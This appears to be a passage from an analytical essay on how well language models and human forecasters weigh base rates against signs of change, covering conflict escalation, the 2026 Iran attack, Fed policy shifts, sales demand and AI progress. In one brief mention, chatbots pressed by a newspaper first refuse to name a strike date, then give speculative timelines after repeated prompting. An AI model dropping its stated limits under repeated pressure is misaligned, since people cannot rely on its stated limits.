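Results on number series apply most directly to questions about numbers, such as ForecastBench's dataset questions. A model that mistakes a temporary change for a lasting one will get these questions wrong for the same reason Qwen did.

News is harder to weigh because it doesn't come with likelihood ratios. Jhang's problems state how often the warning sign appears in each kind of case, so the model only has to combine the numbers. A forecaster who reads that ceasefire talks are going well has to estimate how often such reports appear when a ceasefire follows and when one doesn't. A model that overestimates how strongly the report favors a ceasefire will give it too high a probability, even if the arithmetic is correct.

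Gemini 3.8 Flash was nearly perfect on Jhang's base-rate tables, but in Tao and colleagues' test, its reactions to news matched the market's direction only half the time when it had no notes from earlier rounds. The market is not a perfect standard, but a model that weighed the news well should have agreed with it more often. Success on textbook problems is therefore weak evidence of good judgment about news. Failure on them is more informative, since a model that can't combine stated frequencies is unlikely to do better when it has to guess them.

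In the demand task, the same forecaster can overreact in one setting and underreact in another, and this probably does carry over to real questions. Studies of real questions usually report an average over all of them. That average will mostly reflect overreaction if most of the questions concern stable situations, and underreaction if most concern fast-changing ones. This may be one reason why some studies find that models underreact and others find that they overreact. To find out which fault a model has, researchers would need to score it separately on stable and fast-changing situations.

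The demand task is also easier than real forecasting because the level in the unstable setting moved every week, so 30 weeks of data contained plenty of evidence about how fast it was drifting. Many real processes hold steady for years and then change once. Before the change, the recent record looks just like that of the stable setting, so a forecaster can learn almost nothing from it about how likely a change is.

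## Do models notice real breaks in wars, markets and demand?

The first signs of a break often appear outside the numerical data. Troops may gather at a border, a central banker may hint at a new policy, or a shop may schedule a sale before deaths, prices or purchases change. Language models can read about these events, so they should add most to a statistical formula when a real break is coming. Researchers have tested them on wars, the American bond market and sales.

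### Escalation in 22 countries

In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) asked two models whether armed conflict would escalate in 22 countries. An escalation meant that deaths over the next 30 days exceeded 130% of their recent level. The test has one question per country for each of the latest 30 months, up to February 2026, and 132 of the 660 cases were escalations.

The models answered Yes or No, so Nemkova scores them by F1, which combines precision (the share of Yes answers that were right) and recall (the share of escalations for which the model answered Yes).

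F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect forecaster has an F1 of 1. One who always says Yes has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.20, which gives an F1 of 0.333. One who always says No has an F1 of 0.

The first prompts gave the models only a country's name and a date. Llama-3.3-70B predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven countries with the least English-language news per violent event, such as Myanmar and South Sudan. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases from the four countries with the most (Israel, Iran, Poland and Belarus), so it missed all five escalations there. Nemkova concludes that the models categorize conflicts instead of forecasting them.

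With so little information, they could hardly avoid giving the same answer every month. If a country escalates in 25% of months, the best forecast from its name alone is 25% every month, which always converts to the same Yes or No. F1 also favours Yes answers. In the seven little-covered countries, always saying Yes scored 0.403, while always saying No would have scored 0. Of GPT-4o's 120 No answers, 115 were correct. Press coverage doesn't explain the pattern very well, because Llama also said Yes every month for Ukraine and for Israel, the most heavily covered country.

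Nemkova then ran a fairer test that added the number of violent events in each of three earlier months. The table compares the results with those of a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula that used eleven measures of recent violence but not the country's identity.

| Forecaster | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says Yes | 20% | 100% | 0.333 |
| Logistic regression | 30% | 59% | 0.402 |
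| Llama, country and date only | 24% | 83% | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o, country and date only | 25% | 52% | 0.333 |
| Llama with event counts | 21% | 32% | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o with event counts | 16% | 18% | 0.168 |

Both models answered Yes much less often when given event counts. That alone would lower their F1, so precision is more informative. With the counts, Llama's Yes answers were right 21% of the time and GPT-4o's 16%, compared with 20% for Yes answers given at random. The counts therefore didn't help the models tell dangerous months from ordinary ones.

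The regression had an easier task, however. Nemkova measures escalation as a rise in deaths from a two-week level, and the regression's inputs included both that level and the number of deaths in the latest month. The models had only events, from three months that ended before that latest month began. Knowing the starting level helps a lot, since a return to normal after two unusually calm weeks can count as an escalation. Recent momentum was a poor guide by comparison. A rule that answered Yes whenever deaths had just risen by more than 30% scored about 0.31, worse than always answering Yes.

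*What Drives LLM Self-Reflection* (Nemkova and Indukuri, 2026) removed most of this handicap by giving the same two models death statistics, economic indicators and the output of two machine-learning systems. The models had to predict whether conflict would escalate in the next 14 days, in 310 cases from five countries. Llama's F1 score was 0.278 and GPT-4o's was 0.028, both below the 0.347 from always answering Yes. GPT-4o almost always answered No and caught only one of the 65 escalations. When given only country names, it had answered Yes every month for Myanmar and Sudan, two of the five countries, so a fixed opinion of each country can't fully explain its answers.

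Having Llama review its first answer raised its F1 to as much as 0.379, largely because it then answered Yes more often. The gain did not carry over to 12 other countries. Nemkova and Indukuri also recalibrated Llama's stated confidence, and every version then had a Brier score of 0.165 or 0.166. A constant forecast of 21%, the base rate, would have scored 0.166. Llama's confidence therefore held almost no information about which conflicts were about to get worse, even when it had the evidence.

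That is a clear failure, but the models date from 2024 and answer without reasoning at length first. Models of that kind also did worst on Jhang's story problems.

### The attack on Iran

Newer models faced a real break on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran and a regional war began. The warning signs were public. The Metaculus question *Will the United States attack Iran before April 2026* drew 402 forecasters, and its list of arguments includes the American military build-up and nuclear talks that had just ended without a deal. It also gives a reason for doubt, that countries in the region opposed the use of their airspace.

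In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March and gave five models the news from before each one. The models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and a mid-sized Qwen 3.5, answered 42 questions about what would happen next. The score is 1 minus the average gap between probability and outcome, so a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.50.

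The models averaged 0.71 on the three questions for 27 February, the eve of the attack. Claude scored highest, with 0.81. It argued that the build-up was too large for the American government to back down, calling it "a trap of Trump's own making". GPT-5.4 and Gemini also rated the danger of strikes as serious, but on questions about diplomacy they gave more weight to reports of progress in the talks and treated the troops as a bargaining tool. Those reports, like news of ceasefire talks, probably deserved less weight.

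But the models gave little warning when asked that same day how the confrontation would end. All five predicted a fairly quick and clean resolution, and GPT-5.4 rated a limited nuclear agreement mediated by Oman as the most likely outcome.

Once the war had started, the models predicted more breaks than occurred. By 3 March nine countries were involved and Israeli troops had entered Lebanon. All five models forecast that the war would probably spread further, and their average score on that day's three questions fell to 0.55. Claude, which had scored best on the eve of the war, scored 0.35, far below what it would have scored by answering 50% each time. Gemini gave Britain a fairly high chance of joining the war, partly because opposition politicians were demanding it, and predicted that Iran would abandon the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Neither had happened by mid-March, when the researchers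 stopped tracking outcomes. Kimi did well on both days, scoring 0.77 and 0.78, but three questions are too few to show whether this was skill or luck.

The scoring rule makes the models even harder to compare because it rewards exaggeration. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.58, while a forecast of 100% has an expected score of 0.70. Under the Brier score, the honest forecast of 70% would do better. GPT-5.4's score of 0.63 on the eve of the war may therefore partly reflect moderate probabilities, and some of Claude's results, good and bad, may reflect more extreme ones.

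Li, Li and Zhou also chose the 11 moments in hindsight, partly by asking people in the region which events they remembered most vividly, and people rarely remember days when nothing followed. One question for 27 February hints at its answer by asking what the announcement of a military operation signals. Later news may also have influenced the answers, since one of Claude's for 28 February discusses Mojtaba Khamenei's appointment as supreme leader, which the study dates to 3 March.

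Tournament forecasts avoid these problems. The spring tournament in which Metaculus found bots almost level with professionals ran from 7 January to 15 April, a period that includes the outbreak of the war. But its published results don't separate questions about Iran from the rest. Metaculus Cup rankings also combine results from all questions, though Alexander gives a US attack on Iran as a typical subject. Metaculus instructs its own bots to "put extra weight on the status quo outcome", which is good advice on most questions but would have moved their forecasts in the wrong direction before the attack.

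The companies that sell forecasts have published more detail, though usually after the event. VICO's *Notes on Iran* reports that on 29 January the firm's model put the chance of an American strike within a month at 40%. The strike came 30 days later. A strike was eight times as likely if the true chance was 40% as if it was 5%, so the outcome favours a large departure from a low base rate. The outcome can't show that 40% was a better forecast than 80%, and companies are less likely to publicise their failures, as with the start-up founders' trading profits.

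VICO calls a different forecast its clearest success. On 20 January, it gave a 58% chance that Israel would openly strike Iran again in 2026. If that risk were spread evenly over the rest of the year, the chance of a strike by 28 February would be only about 9%. The firm says its forecast rose into the high 90s well before the attack, which would be far more impressive if an outsider had recorded it. Global Trade Alert (2026) is more careful with its published forecasts by 14 AI agents of when the American strikes will end. It warns readers that it added the entries dated before 13 March retrospectively and that they may reflect hindsight.

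One record, OECD's *AI Models Pressured to Predict US Strike Date on Iran* (2026), dates from 25 February, before the attack. It describes how the *Jerusalem Post* pressed four chatbots for the exact date of a strike. They refused at first, but some offered speculative timelines after repeated prompting. A correct date would have proved little, because even a forecaster who was certain of an attack within a month would have had to spread that probability over about thirty days.

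### Turning points at the Federal Reserve

Central banks usually explain a change of policy, unlike armies, which try to conceal an attack. In *Enhancing Regime Shift Detection Using Unstructured Data*, Yi, Mehra and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could find regime changes in the US government bond market by reading the minutes of the Federal Reserve's policy meetings from 2010 to 2024.

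Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the minutes in consecutive pairs and classified each step as a major pivot, an incremental change or no change. The instructions gave it a base rate of at most one pivot a year and told it to choose "incremental" when in doubt. A statistical test then checked each proposed pivot against 14 daily series, including bond yields, inflation and unemployment. The test fits one model to the 90 days before the date, another to the 90 days after it, and a third to the whole period. It then calculates

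LR = 2 × (log-likelihood before + log-likelihood after − log-likelihood of the single model)

The log-likelihood measures how well a model fits the data. Two separate models always fit at least as well as one, even when nothing has changed, so for each date the researchers also simulated 500 datasets with no break. They accepted a proposal only if its LR was larger than about 95% of the simulated LRs.

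Claude proposed 23 turning points, and 20 of them were among the 26 on the researchers' list, which gives a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.77. The best purely statistical method had a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.65. The researchers also tried adding to Claude's proposals the breaks that a statistical method had found in the market data and Claude considered plausible. This caught three more turning points but added four false alarms, so recall rose to 0.88 and precision fell to 0.77.

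The statistical test did not change Claude's results, because it accepted every proposal by a wide margin. The proposals may all have been sound, or the test may find a break almost anywhere in such data. Running it on ordinary dates would help show which.

Hindsight probably helped Claude. Its training data covers the whole period, so it had very likely read histories of these decisions. The instructions also defined a pivot with examples such as the first rate rise and the moment when the Fed stopped calling inflation "transitory", both of which are on the answer list. GPT-5.5 drafted that list, and the researchers then checked each event against official sources. They point out that GPT-5.5 is not the model they tested, but both models learned from much the same accounts of the period.

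Claude can't have relied on memory alone, though. It missed one of the best-known episodes on the list, the "taper tantrum" of May 2013, when bond prices fell after the Fed's chairman spoke of buying fewer bonds. He spoke between meetings, and Claude had only the minutes of meetings. It also missed the rate rise of March 2023, just after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed.

The model's timing looks better than it would have been in practice. Most of its hits fall on the exact day of the Fed's decision, but the Fed publishes its minutes three weeks after each meeting, so traders would have known about the new policy long before the model could report it. The study is decent evidence that a model can tell a major change of policy from a routine one when policymakers describe both in writing. A useful forecast would have to detect the change before they announce it, which is much harder.

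### Promotions, holidays and sudden demand

Many breaks in sales are scheduled. A company typically starts from a statistical forecast, and a planner adjusts it for promotions, holidays and other events that the formula leaves out. *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 such forecasts at four companies. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Downward adjustments helped much more reliably than upward ones, which more often went in the wrong direction, probably because planners were too optimistic. Planners seem to have done better when they had a strong reason to depart from the formula than when they were tinkering.

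Language models can make the same kind of adjustment. In *JudgeCast*, Kwon, Jeong and Lee (2026) had GPT-5 mini adjust statistical forecasts of daily sales at the drugstore chain Rossmann. The model was given the calendar and the promotion schedule, estimated the effect of each, and could look up earlier adjustments that had worked. The average squared error fell by 29% and the average absolute error by 9%. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so the adjustments probably helped most on days when the original forecast was far off, much as Fildes and colleagues found for people. Some adjustments were unnecessary or in the wrong direction. The statistical forecast had used only past sales, so part of the gain came from the promotion dates, which a better formula could also have used.

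*Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the travel company Trip.com tried an AI agent on a larger break, a steep fall in ticket sales on one Chinese air route over the Spring Festival of 2026. An unadjusted statistical forecast stayed at the pre-holiday level and had an average error of 263% during the holiday. A second statistical method, which was given the holiday dates, had an error of 156%. The agent looked up sales around the same festival in earlier years and cut the forecast sharply, which reduced the error to 33%.

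This was a large downward adjustment, the kind that worked best for human planners. The agent succeeded by using earlier Spring Festivals as its reference class instead of recent weeks. That took forecasting skill, but the case was fairly easy because the holiday comes every year and its date is known long in advance. The result also covers only one holiday on one route.

A language model can also leave the final forecast to a conventional forecasting system. In *EventCast* (2026), the model turns a retailer's plans for promotions and holidays into inputs for such a system. In one market, EventCast had lower errors than its rivals at the two longer horizons, but not at the shortest. Plans probably matter less over a short horizon, when recent sales are still a good guide.

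None of this shows whether models know when to leave a forecast alone. *The Forecast Critic* (Bhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested that more directly by showing models charts of artificial sales data with a promotion coming up. Past promotions had raised sales in some charts and made no difference in others, and the forecast either included a jump for the coming promotion or did not. The model had to say whether the forecast was reasonable. It could fail by accepting a jump when past promotions had made no difference, or by accepting a forecast without one when they had raised sales.

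The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached an F1 of up to 0.84. All the models did worst when past promotions had raised sales and the forecast left out the coming jump. They were more likely to overlook a forecast that missed a break than one that added a false exception. The newer Claude 4 models did worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so general progress in AI had not automatically improved this skill by 2025.

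Unlike the scheduled promotions in that test, the break in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) was unannounced. A language model managed the stock of a product whose average demand doubled from 100 to 200 units. Demand had previously stayed between 46 and 137, but in the first period after the change it was 273. The model wrote that this could be a one-off or the start of a new pattern, and it kept its forecast at 100. One period later, it treated the change as a lasting shift and raised its forecast to 220. This response was close to ideal, since a single high number could have been a fluke and a second one made that unlikely.

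In the same study, the model described shifts in demand that was only varying at random around a constant level. It called one dip "a cooling of the earlier demand spike" and later wrote that a "high-stability regime" had begun. On this kind of demand, the model scored 0.62 and a standard stock-control formula scored 0.78.

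## Forecasting AI progress, where past rates misled

In the stock-control test, demand doubled once and then settled, but AI systems have kept improving year after year. A forecaster who starts from their current abilities, or from how rarely anyone has solved a certain kind of problem, therefore tends to underestimate progress. Mistakes about AI progress also matter more for safety than mistakes about sales, because governments and companies have to prepare for dangerous abilities before any system has them.

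Human forecasters have underestimated AI progress several times. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity and the technologies involved. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to resolve. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of that happening by then. They had also given low probabilities to the scores that language models went on to reach on three benchmarks, with 9.3% for MATH (competition problems), 7.2% for MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and 20.1% for QuALITY (questions about long texts). The experts' probabilities were also too low, at 8.6% for the Olympiad and 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% for the benchmarks, but they averaged two and a half times the superforecasters'.

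The same superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about green technology. Their median forecasts were that machines would capture at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. So they don't underestimate new technology in general. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Contests that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023 had a similar result. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), scores on benchmarks such as MATH were in the far upper tail of forecasters' predictions, and superforecasters missed by the most. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

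### The 5% forecast for 2026

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems, the Millennium Problems. By the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters put the chance that AI would solve one that year at only 5%.

In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians had run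 the proof through several checking programs by the next day, and it passed.

The 5% forecast that AI would solve one of these problems in 2026 was already above the base rate, though it looks like a failure to depart from it. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecaster Dan Mayland estimates that the problems have stood for about 100 years on average and that one has been solved, which suggests roughly 1% a year. Counting only from 2000 gives about 4%. Both rates cover solutions by anyone, so a 5% forecast for AI alone implies that 2026 would be an unusual year.

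Public evidence supported a higher forecast. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Alpöge had used Claude Fable 5 to settle the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The conjecture isn't a Millennium Problem, but a forecaster who took the result seriously should have asked what Alpöge might do with a slightly better model by December.

How bad the 5% was also depends on the exact question, which Alexander doesn't give. Mayland was answering a question from the institute's panel of experts and superforecasters. For that question, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, and Clay's rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. Mayland therefore put the chance at 2% for 2027, but at 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The panel's medians for 2030 were about 20%.

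Other forecasters were answering different questions. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires an AI working alone to produce a proof that appears in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, its 17 forecasters put the chance of that happening before 2030 at 26.5%. Manifold's *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI*, a play-money market, stood at 27% in May. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says that he guided the search and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, so the Riemann proof would not meet the conditions of all these questions.

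| Question | Forecast | Does the Riemann proof count? |
|---|---|---|
| Panel: AI solves or substantially helps to solve one, and Clay recognises it | 2% by 2027 (Mayland); about 20% by 2030 (medians) | Not before late 2028 |
| Metaculus: AI solves one independently, with journal publication | 26.5% before 2030 | Probably not |
| Manifold: AI solves one, market closing at the end of 2027 | 27% | Probably, if the market allows human help |

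Mayland's 2% forecast will almost certainly get an excellent Brier score, because no solution from 2026 can meet Clay's conditions by the end of 2027. But the forecast would have badly misled anyone who read it as the chance that AI would be able to solve such a problem by then.

The Manifold price is the easiest to compare with the 5%. If the chance is spread evenly over time, 27% by the end of 2027 implies about 11% for the rest of 2026. The market's title gives the date as 2028, and if traders went by that, the figure is about 7%. The forecasters Alexander mentions therefore gave a slightly lower probability than this small crowd.

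Hardly anyone came close to predicting when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the institute's panel, put the chance at 7% by December 2027, an estimate he calls "woefully off".

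### How much a miss proves

Events with a true probability of 5% happen one time in twenty, so a single one is evidence against the forecast but cannot refute it. Suppose forecasters are either calibrated about AI, so that their 5% events happen 5% of the time, or much too cautious, so that such events happen 30% of the time. The Riemann proof is six times as likely in the second case. Someone who gave the second case a 20% chance before the proof should now give it 60%.

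Even that conclusion is too strong if people picked the example because the forecast went wrong. If forecasters had correctly given each of twenty unrelated AI events a 5% chance, there would still have been a 64% chance of at least one happening, and people would have written about that one. A fair test would need every low forecast, including those for events that didn't happen.

The four misses from the 2022 tournament look much more damning. If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities multiply to

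0.023 × 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 ≈ 0.00003

or about 1 in 32,000. But all four depended on how fast language models and their relatives improved. In the extreme case where a single cause brings about all four, the chance that they all happen is as high as the chance of the least likely one, 2.3%, or 1 in 43. This makes a big difference when comparing the two groups. Treated as independent, the results favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. With one common cause the ratio is less than 4 to 1, and the four misses count for little more than one.

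The truth is between these extremes, probably closer to the second. The same goes for the two Millennium Problems, which the same generation of models solved within three months of each other. Misses spread over several years are more informative, since forecasters had time to learn from the earlier ones. By 2025 it was well known that people had underestimated language models in 2022, yet many forecasts were too low again. Even so, the misses may reflect only two separate surprises, the rise of large language models and a further acceleration after 2024.

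The record of AI forecasters on AI is far shorter and mixed. In the study of scientific advances described earlier, most models predicted that advances would come later than they did, but on the Metaculus question about how well bots would place, the bots' optimism about AI helped them. Language models have an extra reason to forecast too low, since their training data ends months before anyone asks them a question. If a measure of AI ability grows tenfold a year, a model whose information is six months old starts from about a third of the true level, unless it looks up the latest figure.

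### Past levels and past growth

Much of the dispute is over whether a forecaster should take the base rate from past levels (what AI could do, or how often anyone solved such problems) or from past rates of growth.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, provides the clearest example. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best models' horizon was about one hour. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

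starting horizon × 2^(*t*/*d*)

METR then reported a doubling time of seven months. Later estimates of growth were much higher. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR revised its tasks in 2026, estimates that growth is about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. The table applies each growth rate to the 20 months from March 2025 to November 2026.

| Rule | Doublings in 20 months | Forecast for November 2026 |
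|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 1 hour |
| Doubling every seven months | 2.9 | 7 hours |
| Tenfold growth a year | 5.5 | 46 hours |

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours. Against the 27-hour figure, the no-change forecast was too low by a factor of 27 and the seven-month trend by a factor of almost 4, while the faster trend was too high by a factor of 1.7. The comparison is rough because the figure comes from a newer and harder set of tasks. METR's earlier revision, which added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, had raised the estimated pace of progress.

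No change and the seven-month doubling are both base rates, so forecasters told to start from the base rate still have to choose between them. Choosing between the older growth rate and the faster one since 2024 is no easier, because it means deciding how far back to look. Todd recalls that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress would last or fall back to the old rate, so he often forecast something halfway between. That was a reasonable hedge at the time, but it turned out too low.

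A year later, many forecasters still seem to have been using the old rate. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast a stricter measure, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median year-end forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters. Growth from 1.5 to 3.5 hours in just over eight months means doubling every seven months, almost exactly METR's old figure. Doubling every 3.6 months would have given about 7.5 hours, and Todd had forecast 6. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for one of Anthropic's models.

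The case for trusting growth rates is older than language models. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) argued that nobody can predict individual breakthroughs, but that progress over longer periods has been remarkably regular in fields such as computer hardware, genomics and solar energy. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat either of two mechanical rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that even the median beat trend extrapolation.

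The 2017 argument also explains why trends helped so little with the Millennium Problems. Forecasters couldn't extrapolate from 40% on a benchmark to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so they had to guess how the two were related. When the interviewer asked Mayland whether mathematical benchmarks were a useful reference class, he said he didn't know. Todd thought that solving hard problems with known answers might be a long way from having new ideas, and he gave 7% on this question, though he had followed the trend on most others.

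Extending a trend also requires a sensible scale. Todd says he was slow to see that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. On a log-odds scale, those two steps are nearly equal, and a rise from 10% to 12% is only about a quarter as large. In August 2025 he forecast that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% at the end of 2026. The actual best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

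Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI ability has no good scale. Equal steps on a benchmark may not be equal steps in ability, so the shape of a benchmark chart doesn't prove that progress is steady or accelerating. This is a strong objection to statements such as "AI is improving exponentially", but a weaker one to forecasts of the measured number itself. A regular pattern in METR's results can be useful even if nobody can say how much ability an extra hour represents.

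METR's update also included tasks that call for judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did much worse on them. When asked to design new evaluations of AI, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful. Anyone who concluded from the 27-hour figure that AI could do any three-day job would be making a false exception to the base rate.

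Growth rates can change too. *METR Time Horizons* forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once AI companies were spending a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, the training method behind much of the recent progress. By November 2026 there was no sign of a slowdown, and Kinniment and colleagues still found a doubling about every 3.6 months. Progress may even be speeding up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that AI abilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that most of the increase probably comes from AI doing AI research. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says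 much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. If the finding is right, a forecaster who has only just adopted the post-2024 trend is again using an old rate.

### Is AI a special case?

Todd's review covers about 18 months of forecasts by superforecasters, researchers, company leaders and himself. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts did somewhat better. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and Todd thinks it would have worked well to allow 6 to 18 months for what they promised within 6 months. Two of Todd's own five formal forecasts were far too slow and the other three are within his stated ranges, though his revenue forecast of $225 billion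 may have been too high.

Alexander calls AI an anomaly, a field where techniques that work everywhere else break down, but he adds that some experts see no problem. Those experts have a case, because Todd's examples overlap heavily. Better models raise benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue together. Progress also sped up during the period he covers, so nearly everyone would look too cautious.

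The best evidence on this side is the research group Epoch AI's review of a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Measure | When the survey ran | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
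| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters expected fast progress. They were about right on FrontierMath and RE-Bench, too low on three other measures, and too high on two. Two of the starting scores jumped when OpenAI announced its o3 model around the time of the survey, which made those questions easier for anyone who answered late. Even so, extending the recent trend was enough to forecast most benchmarks a year ahead. Revenue was the large exception. Many respondents assumed it would double or triple, as in earlier years, but it grew nearly fivefold.

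Raising every forecast about AI would not solve the problem. *2025 in AI predictions* lists forecasts that were too fast, including one that gave 60% to an OpenAI model solving a Millennium Problem in 2025. Suppose one forecaster said 60% every year from 2023 to 2026 and another always said 5%. The second would have the better average Brier score, 0.23 against 0.31, despite missing the event when it happened in 2026. If the count starts in 2025, the first does better, with 0.26 against 0.45.

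### Politics does not follow the curve

In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Cleo Nardo (2026) accepts that following trends worked for AI's abilities but doubts that it will work for what comes next. Nardo reviews a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years to 2026. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024. He also predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps, but the propaganda was less severe than he had feared and the split didn't happen. *AI 2027*, a later scenario he helped write, has been roughly on track technically. In that scenario, China merges its AI laboratories by the middle of 2026, but the real laboratories still compete.

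The examples suggest that, so far, extrapolating past growth has worked better for forecasting what AI can do, while assuming no change has worked better for forecasting how society responds. This is more specific than Nardo's conclusion that politics is simply harder to forecast. Kokotajlo's political errors were mostly false exceptions, predictions of dramatic changes that didn't happen, and a forecaster who assumed no change would have avoided them. The respondents in Epoch AI's review made the same kind of error when they expected public concern about technology to rise to 2%. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

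That rule gives little help when AI itself might upset the political status quo. Nardo asks whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI or race, and whether job losses will set off a populist backlash. Neither question can be answered from a chart. When Alexander asked two AI forecasting systems about a treaty between the two countries to slow AI down, with cryptographic checks on data centres, FutureSearch gave a probability of 1% and Preseen 2.2%. He disregarded these forecasts, partly because AI experts have beaten superforecasters at predicting the course of AI. But the experts' clearest wins were on benchmarks, where following the trend worked well, so they are weak evidence that the same experts can predict a treaty.

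## Can prompting, recalibration or training improve the judgment?

Developers who know that a model leans in one direction can try to correct it by changing its instructions, adjusting its forecasts afterwards, improving the harness or training the model further. A correction that only moves all the forecasts up or down won't improve the model's judgment about which cases are exceptions.

### Asking for the base rate first

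Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 38 prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The models answered 100 ForecastBench questions that resolved in December 2024. The control prompt asked only for a probability. Another asked how often similar events had happened, then told the model to adjust that figure for the case at hand. The table shows results for some of the prompts, averaged over the four models.

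| Prompt | Average forecast | Standard deviation of forecasts | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 45.3% | 18.5 points | – |
| Asks how many of 100 similar cases would be Yes | 42.7% | 20.2 points | −0.014 |
| Asks for the base rate first | 42.8% | 20.7 points | −0.011 |
| Asks for step-by-step reasoning | 43.5% | 22.1 points | −0.011 |
| Asks for Bayesian reasoning | 47.6% | 25.0 points | +0.030 |

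None of the improvements was statistically significant in the main analysis. The paper reports an adjusted p-value of 0.774 for the base-rate prompt. Its figures imply that the researchers corrected for the number of tests twice, but correcting once still gives about 0.25. In a simpler analysis, the gain was 0.016 and significant (p = 0.036), but that analysis treated the four models' answers to the same question as independent.

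Even if the gain is real, it may not reflect better judgment about individual cases. The two prompts with the largest improvements also produced the lowest average forecasts. Since models often lean towards Yes, a prompt that lowers every forecast a little can improve the score without helping the model recognise exceptions. The same doubt applies to Lu and Zhang's base-rate prompt, in which they told Qwen that most answers were No.

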